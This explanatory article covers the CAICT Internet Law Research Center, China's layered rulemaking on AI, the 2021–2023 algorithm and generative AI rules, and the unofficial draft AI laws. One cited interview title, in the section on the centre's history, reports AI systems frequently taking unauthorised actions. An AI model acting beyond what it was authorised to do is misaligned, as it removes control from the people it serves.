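# The CAICT Internet Law Research Center and its analysis of Chinese AI law

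## What the centre is and whom it advises

The Internet Law Research Center (互联网法律研究中心) is a unit of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for telecoms and industry. The centre's staff study the law of the internet, data, online platforms and artificial intelligence. They advise government departments on legislation and publish a yearly survey of internet law in China and abroad.

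As of late 2026, China has no comprehensive national AI law, though one is in preparation. Officials govern AI through general statutes on cybersecurity and data, and through a growing number of narrow rules. Many of those rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator for online content, data and generative AI services. The centre is one of several institutes and law schools that advise rule-makers, but it makes no rules itself. It is hard to establish how much influence any of these advisers has.

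### A legal unit inside a technical institute

The centre described its mandate in the notes on the editors of Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the English edition of a book it produced with the technology company Tencent. Its staff research law and policy for communications, the internet and big data, give "legislative and policy advice to relevant government departments", and run a channel between government and companies. The note also lists international rules, market opening and institutional reform under the World Trade Organization. It does not list AI, even though the book is about AI. The centre seems to have begun as a telecoms-law office and then taken on the internet, data and finally AI, but the note gives no history to confirm this.

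DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile of CAICT from a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy, lists the centre as one of the academy's subordinate arms. Much of the academy's other work described there is engineering. CAICT was a key technical certifier in China's 5G trials, and it takes part in security reviews of network products. Its experts sit on working groups of TC260, the national committee for information security standards. The academy's own entry on the website of the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body, is titled *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology* and lists policy support alongside testing and certification. The centre's lawyers therefore have colleagues who test the products, which is presumably an advantage when a draft rule depends on what is technically feasible.

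The centre existed by 2017, the year the Chinese edition of the Tencent book was published, but no record found so far gives its founding date. He Bo (何波) was its director in August 2026, according to *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发！专访中国信通院何波*, an interview in the newspaper Time Weekly (袁 and 赵, 2026). Li Haiying (李海英) and Fang Yu (方禹) may have led the centre earlier, but no record found so far confirms it. The records also don't show how the centre relates to CAICT's Policy and Economics Research Institute.

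CAICT, the centre and individual researchers all publish on the same subjects, so attribution needs care. CAICT (中国信通院 for short in Chinese) issued the first Internet Law White Paper, 中国信通院's *互联网法律白皮书（2017 年）* (2017), in its own name and presented it as the academy's research. The survey's latest successor, 中国信通院's *互联网法治研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), or Research Report on the Rule of Law on the Internet, has the centre's name on the cover, but CAICT holds the copyright. 中国信通院's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, is a publication of CAICT as a whole. The Tencent book's attribution is ambiguous because the publisher lists CAICT as an editor and then describes the centre. When He Bo talks to a newspaper, the opinions are those of an individual researcher, despite the job title, unless He Bo says otherwise.

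### Who makes which rules

Chinese legislation comes in ranks, and a lower rank may not contradict a higher one. Four of them matter for AI.

| Rank | Who adopts it | Who usually drafts it | An example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | A committee of the Congress, or a ministry working through the State Council | The Cybersecurity Law, with an AI provision since its 2025 amendment |
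| State Council regulation (行政法规) | The State Council, China's cabinet | A ministry or the CAC, with review by the Ministry of Justice | The Network Data Security Management Regulation, with duties for generative AI services |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | One or more ministries or the CAC | The same bodies | The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, 2023 |
| Local regulation (地方性法规) | A provincial or city people's congress | Local government departments or committees of that congress | Shanghai's 2022 regulation on promoting the AI industry |

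A rule's legal rank limits the penalties it can set. A ministry can use a departmental rule to spell out penalties that a law or State Council regulation already provides. Where neither exists, it can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. Departmental rules are faster to make because they don't need a vote of the Congress. In *E法同行 向上向海｜立法有民意，反诈护民生，智能当向善* (2026), an article on its news site 中国网信网, the CAC describes its AI rulemaking as "small, fast, agile" (小快灵), meaning narrow rules made quickly for one problem at a time.

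Technical standards fall outside these ranks but can determine what a rule means in practice. In March 2025, the CAC, MIIT and two other bodies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content. A mandatory national standard accompanied the measures and set out how companies were to apply the labels. CAICT's seats on standards committees give it influence at this level.

The CAC led on those labelling measures, as it had on the Interim Measures of 2023, which it issued with six other bodies, including MIIT. The centre is a research unit of MIIT, but it spends much effort on the CAC's rules, partly because MIIT signs many of them and needs lawyers who can explain what they commit it to.

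MIIT also has enforcement powers over AI, which its general office listed in July 2025, according to CAICT's 2025 survey. These include inspecting whether generative AI providers meet their safety responsibilities and penalising those that do not. Within the industrial and telecoms sector, MIIT can also penalise generative AI providers that neglect the security of their training data. The ministry writes AI rules too. In August 2025 it published draft measures on ethics reviews for AI research and development, which list activities that would need a second review by outside experts.

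The division of labour among regulators is still changing. In July 2026 the CAC published a new draft of the Internet Information Services Measures, a State Council regulation that dates from 2000. According to *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见*, a notice on the technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体), the draft has 94 articles and a new section on AI services. It makes the CAC responsible for overall coordination, the telecoms regulator (MIIT) for managing the internet industry, and the police for protecting network security. Anyone offering an internet information service would need the telecoms regulator's approval. Because the CAC's draft would set MIIT's powers, MIIT has good reason to want its own analysis of it.

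DigiChina put this more bluntly in 2018, when it read CAICT's white papers on big data, blockchain and AI partly as an attempt by MIIT "to assert a role" while other centres of power were also setting standards and strategy. That judgment predates generative AI and concerned CAICT's technical papers, not the centre's legal surveys. It is still a useful caution, because the centre's publications on CAC rules come from an institute with a stake in how MIIT and the CAC share the work, though that does not make them MIIT's official position.

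### Other legal advisers on AI

The centre's nearest counterpart is the institute for policy and law at CCID (赛迪研究院), another MIIT research body. The institute is also called the Industry and Information Technology Legal Service Centre. The institute's director, Peng Jian (彭健), introduced the October 2025 issue of its journal, 赛迪研究院's *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), as a reference for policymakers, industry and users. The issue covers large AI models that run on phones, home devices and factory equipment instead of in a data centre.

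The centre's 2025 survey covers a year of legislation, enforcement and court cases on data, AI, platforms and security, at home and abroad. The CCID issue instead examines one type of product in detail, down to particular software permissions. Phone assistants, for example, often rely on an accessibility permission meant for disabled users, which lets software read everything on the screen and simulate taps. CCID proposed that providers obtain separate consent for this permission rather than bundle it into a general agreement. The issue also contains proposals to divide responsibility among device makers, model providers and app developers, to let companies test products in a regulatory sandbox, and to consider a dedicated AI governance body that would coordinate the regulators. It reads much more like a set of requests to lawmakers than the centre's survey does, though one issue of one journal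 is a small sample.

The Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is not under any ministry, since CASS reports directly to the State Council. Its scholars publish academic work, and a group led by CASS has written a full proposed AI statute, the Model Law. The government has at times formally commissioned their work. In DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History*, the CASS legal scholar Zhou Hanhua recalls that the State Council's informatization office commissioned a CASS team in 2003 to form a research group on personal information protection. The Personal Information Protection Law followed in 2021, after many other people had also contributed.

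Universities rely more on projects and on their professors' positions to advise government. At China University of Political Science and Law, the director of the Institute of Cyber Law is also a researcher at a cyberspace governance base under the CAC and the education ministry, according to the university's staff profile *LI Huaisheng* (2020). Tsinghua University's Center for Internet Governance, which dates from 2016, takes research commissions from the CAC, the state planning agency and the market regulator, according to the university's description of the centre (清华大学). MIIT's lawyers have a permanent channel to their ministry, but on a CAC draft they compete with academics whom the CAC pays or appoints directly.

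Researchers at these institutes read and help with each other's work, so "compete" may be too strong a word. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT thanked China University of Political Science and Law and the CASS Institute of Law for guidance and support, along with Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A CAICT researcher also joined a group of academics in writing the Scholars' Draft, an unofficial rival to the Model Law. When several institutes recommend the same thing, their agreement may be less independent than it appears.

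### What is known about influence

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, has traced how Chinese AI rules are made. *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel", in which public concerns and ideas pass through successive stages before a regulator writes them into a rule. *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) updates this description. Think tanks, academics and government advisers make up one of the funnel's stages.

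In his account of the rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and similar generated content, advisers do their main work before a public draft exists, when officials are still choosing what kind of rule to write. The account, published online by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), begins with face-swap videos that caught the public's attention. Between 2017 and 2020 the concern moved through the bureaucracy. Regulators took stopgap measures against particular applications while asking policy analysts and technical organisations close to government to explore different ways of intervening.

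A 2022 Carnegie Endowment analysis called CAICT "an influential think tank under the MIIT" and treated its work as an approach to AI governance in its own right, separate from the CAC's. It also noted that the CAC's three-year plan for governing algorithms would need input from many of the regulators that had co-signed it, including the MIIT. This is an informed judgment about CAICT as a whole, and it would be a stretch to apply it to the Internet Law Research Center alone.

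Firmer evidence of influence would identify who commented, what they asked for and which words changed, as a case from Shanghai does. When the CAC was consulting on its measures for certifying exports of personal data, staff of a local company, Chaji (Shanghai) Information Technology, noticed that Article 8 of the draft let companies apply for certification voluntarily but had no provision for renewing it. They raised this through a neighbourhood office that collects comments on internet legislation. The final Article 8 has a second paragraph requiring companies that want to continue to apply six months before their certificate expires. The story comes from *法治之光点亮清朗之城 网络法治护航高质量发展* (2026), an article by 上观新闻 (Shanghai Observer) that the CAC republished during a publicity campaign for internet law, so it was picked as a success.

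Participation is easier to document than influence on a law's text. The same campaign featured a Shanghai school pupil who surveyed fellow students and sent in proposals on a draft law against online abuse. 中国网信网 reported the proposals but did not link any of them to a change in the text. CAICT's record is similar. DigiChina reported that the academy's experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, but did not name the experts or the articles they worked on.

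There is less evidence of the centre's own influence. The centre says it advises government departments, without naming a department or draft, and no one has yet matched any of its comments to a clause in a finished AI rule. If Sheehan is right about the timing, even an effective adviser would leave roughly this record, because a memo to officials who are still weighing their options leaves nothing public to compare with the final text. The missing record is therefore only weak evidence against the centre's influence, and no evidence for it.

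## 2017 to 2022: from internet law to rules for algorithms

The centre's earliest known work on AI is its contribution to a book written with Tencent Research Institute, Tencent AI Lab and Tencent's open platform, a service for outside developers. The English edition, *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative*, came out in October 2020 with 32 chapters. The Chinese edition is usually dated to 2017. That date fits the book's contents, since the opening chapter draws on a survey from May and June 2017 and the chapter on law begins with a government plan published that July.

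### The book with Tencent

That plan, the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, called for an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and security assessment by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China. The book's chapter on law, Tencent Research Institute's *Ten Trends in Artificial Intelligence Law* (2021), treats the plan as a message to the legal profession. It highlights the call for AI laws and ethical rules, support for "smart courts" that use AI to collect evidence and analyse cases, and a new kind of training that combines AI with a second field such as law. Only the first of these points is about how the law should deal with AI.

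The opening chapter comes closer to addressing liability, data and bias, but only in outline. It lists "algorithmic accountability", compliance with existing law, sound data and algorithms, and privacy protection as conditions for public trust in AI, without specifying who is responsible for each.

Most of the chapter reports the 2017 survey, which drew 2,968 responses. More than half of the respondents worked in jobs connected with AI, and the chapter warns against applying the results to China as a whole. For legal work such as contracts and lawsuits, 39 percent wanted humans to do most of it with help from AI. About 83 percent of those who called themselves very knowledgeable about AI expected it to benefit society, compared with 59 percent of those with little understanding of it. The chapter suggests that poor understanding may lead to an "ignorant fear" of AI. The results would look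 the same if people who know AI well tend to work on it and expect to gain from it, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

An AI company would naturally prefer the first explanation, and Tencent Research Institute ran the survey on Tencent's own questionnaire platform. The chapter's credits nevertheless name all four bodies, with the centre representing CAICT. The chapter on law has the same joint credit, so none of these arguments can safely be attributed to the centre alone.

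Tencent had a large stake in AI law. In November 2019 a Shenzhen court ruled that copyright protected a news article written by Dreamwriter, Tencent's writing software, and that a Shanghai company had infringed the copyright. No Chinese court had taken that position so clearly before, according to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Court Backs Copyrights for AI-Created Works* (2020). Tencent also runs WeChat, which combines messaging, social media and payments and so comes under many of the platform rules that the centre studies.

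Working with Tencent fits the centre's stated task of linking government and business, and CAICT worked with other companies too. Its report on the state of the internet industry, *中国互联网行业发展态势暨景气指数报告（2019年）* (2019), thanks the video company iQIYI and the network company Wangsu for their support. No record found so far shows who paid for the Tencent book or who drafted which chapter. The co-authorship is a reason to read the book's optimism about AI with some care, though it is stronger evidence of whom the centre worked with than of what it told officials.

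### What the white papers count as internet law

The academy's legal advice is easier to see in CAICT's *互联网法律白皮书（2018年）* (2018), the second Internet Law White Paper. CAICT published it in December 2018 under its own name, and the text does not mention the centre. The centre probably did much of the work, since its name is on the cover of the white paper's 2025 successor. The 2018 paper covers a year of foreign legislation, then a year of Chinese legislation, and ends with advice on four statutes that the national legislature planned to pass.

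CAICT took its categories for Chinese law from a Communist Party decision on the rule of law, which called for better legislation on online information services, network security and "network social management" (网络社会管理). CAICT used the last category for e-commerce, ride-hailing, connected cars, online finance, advertising and the protection of minors. The white paper also includes laws that are not about the internet, such as the law against defaming heroes and martyrs, which is included because it requires network operators to stop transmitting defamatory material.

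An appendix lists legislation made or revised since the Party congress of 2012, arranged by legal rank. Only 15 of its 76 entries are laws and seven are State Council regulations. Another 23 are departmental rules, 26 are "normative documents" (规范性文件), which rank lower still, and five are interpretations by the top court and prosecutors. Ministries and the CAC were thus already writing most internet law years before generative AI. For online content alone, CAICT described a "1+8" system, with a central set of rules on internet news and eight others for services such as search, live-streaming and microblogs.

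The foreign survey begins with laws on personal information. CAICT counted 127 countries with such laws and described the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), California's new privacy law and measures under way in Brazil and India.

CAICT saw governments both easing cross-border data flows and extending their jurisdiction abroad. The EU was removing barriers to the movement of non-personal data within its borders and had agreed with Japan to treat each other's privacy protection as equivalent. The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 authorised American law enforcement to obtain data that companies operating in the United States stored abroad. CAICT called this "long-arm jurisdiction" (长臂管辖) and applied the same label to the GDPR, which can bind companies with no office in the EU.

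The sections on cybersecurity and content also list laws in short entries, with little on how they worked in practice. Singapore had passed a cybersecurity act covering critical infrastructure in 11 sectors. Germany now required social networks with more than two million users there to remove defamatory, neo-Nazi and violent content. CAICT observed that Europe and the United States had long avoided imposing a strict duty on platforms to check content in advance, but that terrorism and false political advertising were making governments reconsider.

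The survey covers AI under new technologies, almost entirely as industrial strategy. Its examples include a White House committee on AI and a British plan to support the AI industry. The same section describes actual regulation of cryptocurrencies and connected devices, such as a California law requiring reasonable security in devices from routers to smart-home equipment. In late 2018, then, CAICT was treating AI as something states competed over, and had little AI regulation to report.

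That had changed by December 2021, when CAICT published a white paper on global digital governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Published CAICT Global Digital Governance White Paper*, the paper's subjects include cross-border data, digital taxes, digital currencies and the making of international rules for AI.

### Platform duties and the data laws of 2021

Chinese law already required more of platforms than Western law did. Under the principle of "primary responsibility" (主体责任), a platform has to police what happens on its service without waiting for an order. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* calls this a basic principle of China's platform governance. CAICT reported that the CAC applied the principle in its microblog rules of February 2018, which also required real-name registration and a system for refuting rumours. It described the E-Commerce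 Law, passed that August, as making platform liability stricter and more complete. In the white paper, CAICT presents these duties with approval and does not discuss the burdens they place on companies or users.

CAICT's advice on personal information was friendlier to business. It wanted a single national statute, but asked lawmakers to take full account of industry's needs and vary the rules by sector. Online healthcare would face strict standards, ride-hailing and online finance slightly lighter ones, and retail and e-commerce moderate ones. Construction and electricity, which handled little personal data, would need only a few prohibitions. In the white paper's most direct advice on AI, CAICT also called for clear rules on collecting and using data, partly because companies that used AI commercially were finding it hard to comply with existing law.

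The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021. In *個人信息保護法的亮點與適用*, the legal scholar Wang Liming (王利明) calls it China's first dedicated, comprehensive law on the subject, which is what CAICT had asked for. Its strictest rules apply to sensitive information, such as biometric data and religious belief, whichever industry holds it, rather than following the grading by sector that CAICT had proposed. CAICT had also proposed a specialised agency to end overlapping and patchy supervision, but the law divides enforcement among several departments, coordinated by the CAC.

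CAICT suggested that the Data Security Law focus on national interests in data and the security of networks and industry. It proposed that the law grade data by importance, name the responsible regulators and require risk assessments. The final text, adopted in June 2021, does grade data. It also adds a top category of "national core data" (国家核心数据), as 段志超, 蔡克蒙 and 胡敏喆 explain in *开启数据安全治理新篇章* (2021), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun.

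The law also reflects the concern about foreign governments' reach. The white paper had noted that, without international rules, states were turning to domestic law to defend their "data sovereignty". Under the final law, a company that improperly gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency can be fined up to five million yuan if the consequences are serious. Under Article 2 of the official text, the law also covers data processing abroad that harms China's national security or its citizens' rights.

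These matches are weak evidence of influence, because CAICT was commenting on projects already under way. The legislature had put both laws on its five-year plan in September 2018, three months before the white paper appeared, and the first draft of the Data Security Law followed in July 2020, according to Conventus Law (2021), a legal news site. Grading data was not CAICT's idea alone, and its more distinctive proposals, for rules by sector and a specialised privacy agency, were not adopted.

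A third statute on CAICT's list was a Telecommunications Law. CAICT argued that telecoms regulation rested on a State Council regulation from 2000 and on MIIT's departmental rules, and that new security and consumer protection problems required a higher-ranking law. It may well have been right, but such a law would also give MIIT, its own ministry, a firmer legal basis. This suggests that MIIT's interests shaped the advice at least as much as any company's did.

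No Internet Law White Paper from 2019 to 2022 has been found, but other CAICT reports show how it judged the two new data laws. In September 2021, after the legislature had passed both laws, CAICT's *中国互联网行业发展态势暨景气指数报告* (2021) still listed weak rules on data, platform conduct and workers' rights among the internet industry's deep problems. Three months later, CAICT's *大数据白皮书* (2021), a white paper on big data, said that the framework of China's data law was complete in preliminary form but that the rules for trading data were still exploratory. The two reports suggest that CAICT thought the main statutes were in place but still lacked detailed rules.

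### The algorithm recommendation rules

The CAC had already published a draft of one set of those detailed rules, the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in August 2021. DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) described the draft as the first of its kind. The CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator jointly issued the final version as a departmental rule, which took effect on 1 March 2022. No comment on the rule by the centre or its staff has been found, although MIIT was one of the issuers.

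The provisions apply to online services that use algorithms to push personalised content, rank items, filter search results or dispatch workers such as delivery riders. The official Chinese text also covers algorithms for "generation and synthesis" (生成合成), a category that became very important a year later.

The user-choice duty had a precedent in the Personal Information Protection Law. Guohai Securities' *深度解析《个人信息保护法》* (2021), a brokerage's guide to that law, sets out the law's rules on automated decisions. Companies must make such decisions transparently and may not use them to charge people unreasonably different prices. Companies that use them to send people content or marketing must offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

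The algorithm provisions made this a product requirement. A provider must tell users that it is using a recommendation algorithm and explain the basic principles. It must offer either results that aren't based on the user's characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, and if the user switches them off, it must stop them at once. It must also let users delete the tags it has attached to them. According to a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the off switch set a global precedent for regulating specific algorithms.

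The final text was weaker on bias than the draft. The CAC dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", according to DigiChina's annotated translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The CAC also added protections for older users and a ban on using algorithms to unreasonably restrict competitors, which DigiChina thought probably reflected the market regulator's involvement.

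A departmental rule can impose only limited penalties. Where no higher law applies, regulators start with warnings, public criticism or orders to correct the problem. If a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to Digital Policy Alert's translation. Such a fine is trivial for a large platform. A breach that also violates the Personal Information Protection Law exposes the company to that law's much heavier fines.

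The filing duty (备案) applies to providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning that people can use them to spread views or organise. Within ten working days of launching the service, the provider enters its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment in a CAC system. If the paperwork is complete, the CAC or its provincial office issues a filing number, which the provider must display. Unlike a licence, the filing is not needed before the service starts. The filings give the regulator a register of who runs which algorithm, with each company's own description.

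Algorithm filing began with these provisions, and Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, a consultancy's guide, identifies them as the origin of the filing trigger in later AI rules, including those on deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling. The category of services covered, those with "public opinion" attributes, is older. In November 2018 the CAC issued rules on security assessments for such services, including forums, chat groups and live-streaming. A month earlier it had proposed that blockchain information services file with the regulator and undergo a security assessment before launching new functions. CAICT's 2018 white paper listed both under new technologies and treated them as ordinary internet law.

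The officials who later wrote rules for chatbots therefore had little to invent on this point. A filing system, a test for who must use it and a definition that included generated content had been in force for nearly nine months when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule requiring an off switch was harder to reuse unchanged, because someone who types a question into a chatbot has asked for the answer.

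## 2023 and 2024: the generative AI rules and the first drafts of an AI law

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI. It took comments until 10 May, approved a revised text on 23 May and issued it on 10 July with six other bodies. The final rules, called the Interim Measures, were much easier on companies than the draft. The legal scholar Fujio Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the change as an abrupt turn towards innovation. The July text didn't settle which AI systems need the strictest supervision. Two groups of scholars proposed answers in full drafts of an AI law, and a CAICT researcher, Cheng Ying (程莹), helped write one of them.

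### From the April draft to the July rules

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the April draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The table compares the draft with the official text of the Interim Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public in mainland China |
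| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Banned output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop and remove it, correct the model and report to regulators, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
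| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Penalties where no higher law applies | Warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, then suspension, with no fine |

The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, say it is misleading to read the draft as covering research and development in its own right, as the English translation seems to, because the Chinese text also required a service to the public. But the draft didn't define "the public", and they asked whether a model licensed to a single company for in-house use would count. The July text settles most such cases. A bank that builds an assistant for its own staff falls outside the Interim Measures until it opens the assistant to customers. A company that serves the public must still follow the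 rules on training data, so developing a public chatbot isn't exempt.

The July text limits the security assessment to services that could actually influence public opinion, as seven Chinese scholars had proposed. Sun and Zeng reported the proposal in June 2023. No one has documented as close a match between the centre's advice and a final rule, though the match doesn't prove that the CAC took the idea from the scholars. Sun and Zeng later compared the two texts in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, where they note that eleven companies had reportedly completed algorithm filings and "received approval" by 4 September. The earlier algorithm rules required no such approval, so for chatbots the filing seems to have worked more like a licence.

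The softer duty on training data probably mattered more to companies than the dropped fine, because they could still be fined under the data and cybersecurity laws. Chinese companies and lawyers had doubted that anyone could guarantee the truth of data from the open internet or from other models.

Some parts of the July text are stricter. Providers must report illegal content and illegal use to regulators. During inspections, they must explain their training data and algorithms and provide technical and data support. The CAC can also have other bodies block foreign services that break the rules.

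The text provides for "categorised and graded supervision" (分类分级监管), meaning different rules for different kinds and levels of AI, but it doesn't define any grades. Article 16 leaves each regulator to work out the details for its own field.

Outsiders disagree about how carefully the CAC prepared the draft. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls it "a makeshift effort" to assert control over what language models produce. Kawashima sees signs of long preparation, such as detailed rules for pre-training and data labelers. Both may be right, since the draft combined procedures from earlier rules with demands that developers could hardly meet.

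The turn has several plausible explanations. Sun and Zeng credit comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes affiliated with bodies such as MIIT. The official press briefing, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, cites Xi Jinping's instruction to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks, given at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. The legal scholar Han Xuzhi (2024), in *人工智能法的调整范围*, dates that meeting to 28 April, seventeen days after the draft appeared. The six other bodies also had to agree to the text, and several of them are responsible for promoting industry or science. Xi's instruction would have made it easier for all these groups to get the changes they wanted.

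CAICT may have been among the MIIT institutes that commented, but Sun and Zeng don't name them. That spring, CAICT introduced China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI products, which more than 40 organisations had helped draft. No 2023 commentary by the centre or its staff on either version of the rules has been found, and He Bo's known remarks on AI and copyright came later. The closest substitute is Cheng Ying's May 2024 essay, which includes companies' complaints about how AI supervision was working.

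### Cheng Ying's case for an AI law

The State Council's legislative plan for 2023, published that June, listed an AI bill among those it was preparing to send to the national legislature. A journal at Beihang University in Beijing invited supporters of both unofficial drafts to write about what an AI law should contain. CAICT's contributor, Cheng Ying (2024), wrote *论人工智能法的立法定位*, or "On the legislative positioning of an AI law".

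Cheng signed the essay as a senior engineer at CAICT's Policy and Economics Research Institute. The essay doesn't mention the Internet Law Research Center, and no record found so far shows that Cheng belonged to it. The essay is therefore best read as the work of one CAICT researcher. Cheng had also just helped write the Scholars' Draft.

Cheng wants the law to balance four relationships, the first of which is between promotion and control. The law should provide incentives for research, skills, data and computing power, and respond to companies' calls for looser intellectual property rules. It should also set out companies' duties and the state's powers. Cheng recommends supervising companies while they operate and treating them leniently if they correct problems afterwards.

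Cheng thinks the AI law is "better coarse than fine" (宜粗不宜细). It would state general principles and allow trials in regulatory sandboxes, while industry-specific laws would settle matters such as road tests for self-driving cars and liability for medical AI.

A new law must also fit with the Civil Code and the data laws, which already deal with deepfakes and facial recognition to some extent. Cheng reports that assessments of large models partly overlap with ethics reviews, and that companies commonly struggle to tell where one ends and the other begins. This is the essay's most concrete criticism of existing practice, and it suggests that the easier rules of July 2023 had not made compliance simple. The essay calls for a single assessment system and clarity about which regulators are in charge.

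The last relation is between domestic law and international governance. Cheng wants a law flexible enough to keep pace with rules abroad and to support China's part in writing them.

The essay then makes six proposals, starting with a narrower scope for the law. Cheng describes China as near the front but still catching up, and argues that uniform rules would slow it down. Cheng proposes that the law define high-risk AI and foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. It should take account of how a system is used, what it can do and how many users it has, and relax controls on other AI.

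Cheng's second proposal is industrial support. The essay lists weaknesses in original theory and supply chains, and continuing American pressure. Its remedies include public money for basic technology and key hardware and software, government procurement, donation funds for AI research, larger tax deductions for research, and tax breaks for venture capital. It also suggests new ways of evaluating researchers and rewarding them when their results reach the market.

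The third would make more training data available. According to Cheng, most Chinese developers train large models on foreign open-source datasets, while domestic datasets rely heavily on local government portals and major news sites. Copyright keeps better material, such as commercial data and the academic database CNKI, out of the domestic datasets. Cheng would allow training on copyrighted works under a "fair use" rule and relax the requirement that companies use data only for its original purpose.

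The fourth concerns liability. If a start-up builds a legal-advice app on another company's model, Chinese rules tend to hold the start-up responsible for what the app produces, even though the start-up has little control over the model. Cheng would divide responsibility between the model's developer and those who build on it, and hold users responsible for their own conduct. A "notice and takedown" rule would protect a service that acts promptly on complaints. Developers of open-source models, which others can use and adapt, would be exempt from liability.

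The fifth proposal would give small firms simpler filings, fewer details to register, and easier and cheaper access to sandboxes and testing. Cheng argues that identical duties favour large companies, which can better afford to comply. The sixth would allow for new coordinating bodies, because general-purpose AI spans the responsibilities of existing regulators.

The two kinds of relief for developers can conflict. Exempting the developer of an open-source model shifts more of the risk to whoever builds a product with it. As Sun and Zeng pointed out about the 2023 draft, that includes smaller businesses that can't train their own models. The essay cites surveys for its claims about data and small firms but doesn't give their size or method, so it is better evidence of what companies were telling CAICT than of how common the problems were.

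### Training on a newspaper archive

Cheng sets out the proposed fair-use test in a note to the essay. Training on a copyrighted work would need no permission or payment if the use was transformative, did not affect the work's normal exploitation and did not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's legitimate interests. The developer would still have to respect the author's right to be credited.

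Suppose a company copies a newspaper's archive of two million articles to train a chatbot, without asking or paying. A use is transformative if it serves a new purpose. The newspaper published the articles to inform readers, while the company wants its model to learn how language works and what the articles report. Training a general-purpose chatbot has a good chance of counting as transformative. Training a service that answers questions about the news by summarising the newspaper's own reports is much less likely to count, because the service also informs readers about the news.

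The normal exploitation test is harder to apply. The newspaper sells subscriptions and access to its archive. If the chatbot can reproduce whole articles, people have less reason to pay for either, and the company fails the test. If the chatbot blocks such output, the question is whether selling training licences is also part of the newspaper's normal business. If it is, copying without a licence always costs the newspaper a sale, and almost no training on a commercial archive would pass. If it isn't, the newspaper loses a new source of income just as it becomes valuable. The note doesn't resolve this question, though most of the money at stake depends on it.

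The last condition allows some harm, since only unreasonable harm counts. A few lost licence fees might be acceptable, but a collapse in subscriptions presumably would not be. The note doesn't specify how to measure harm or who has to prove it.

Even a company that passes would have to credit the authors. It could easily name the newspaper on a web page about its training data, but naming the right journalist in each answer would be harder, because a model usually can't trace a sentence back to one article. The Scholars' Draft has an easier version of this duty. Its English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), requires a developer to mark the source of the data conspicuously, which the web page might satisfy.

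The Interim Measures require training data to come from lawful sources, so a company that broke through the paywall to get the articles could still be in breach even if its use of them passed the fair-use test. They also forbid infringing intellectual property during training, but don't specify when training does so. Cheng's test would fill that gap, mostly in developers' favour.

### Critical AI or a negative list

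The Scholars' Draft, a 96-article text by Cheng and six university scholars, appeared in March 2024. It addresses the question of grades with a category called "critical AI", which covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a level of computing power, size and use that the draft does not set.

Zhang and colleagues' draft would require every developer and provider to assess security risks before offering a product. For critical AI, it would also require a dedicated security unit, a named person in charge, registration, yearly risk assessments and an emergency plan. If critical AI harmed someone, its provider would have to pay compensation unless it proved it was not at fault. Fines for serious breaches could reach 50 million yuan or five percent of the previous year's turnover, far more than a departmental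 rule could impose.

The CASS group's Model Law uses a negative list of AI products and services that need a permit. The first version, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), requires the permit for research and development as well as supply. Applicants must be legal entities established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. A national AI office would check the paperwork within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days of accepting the application. Products and services not on the list would have to be filed with the regulator.

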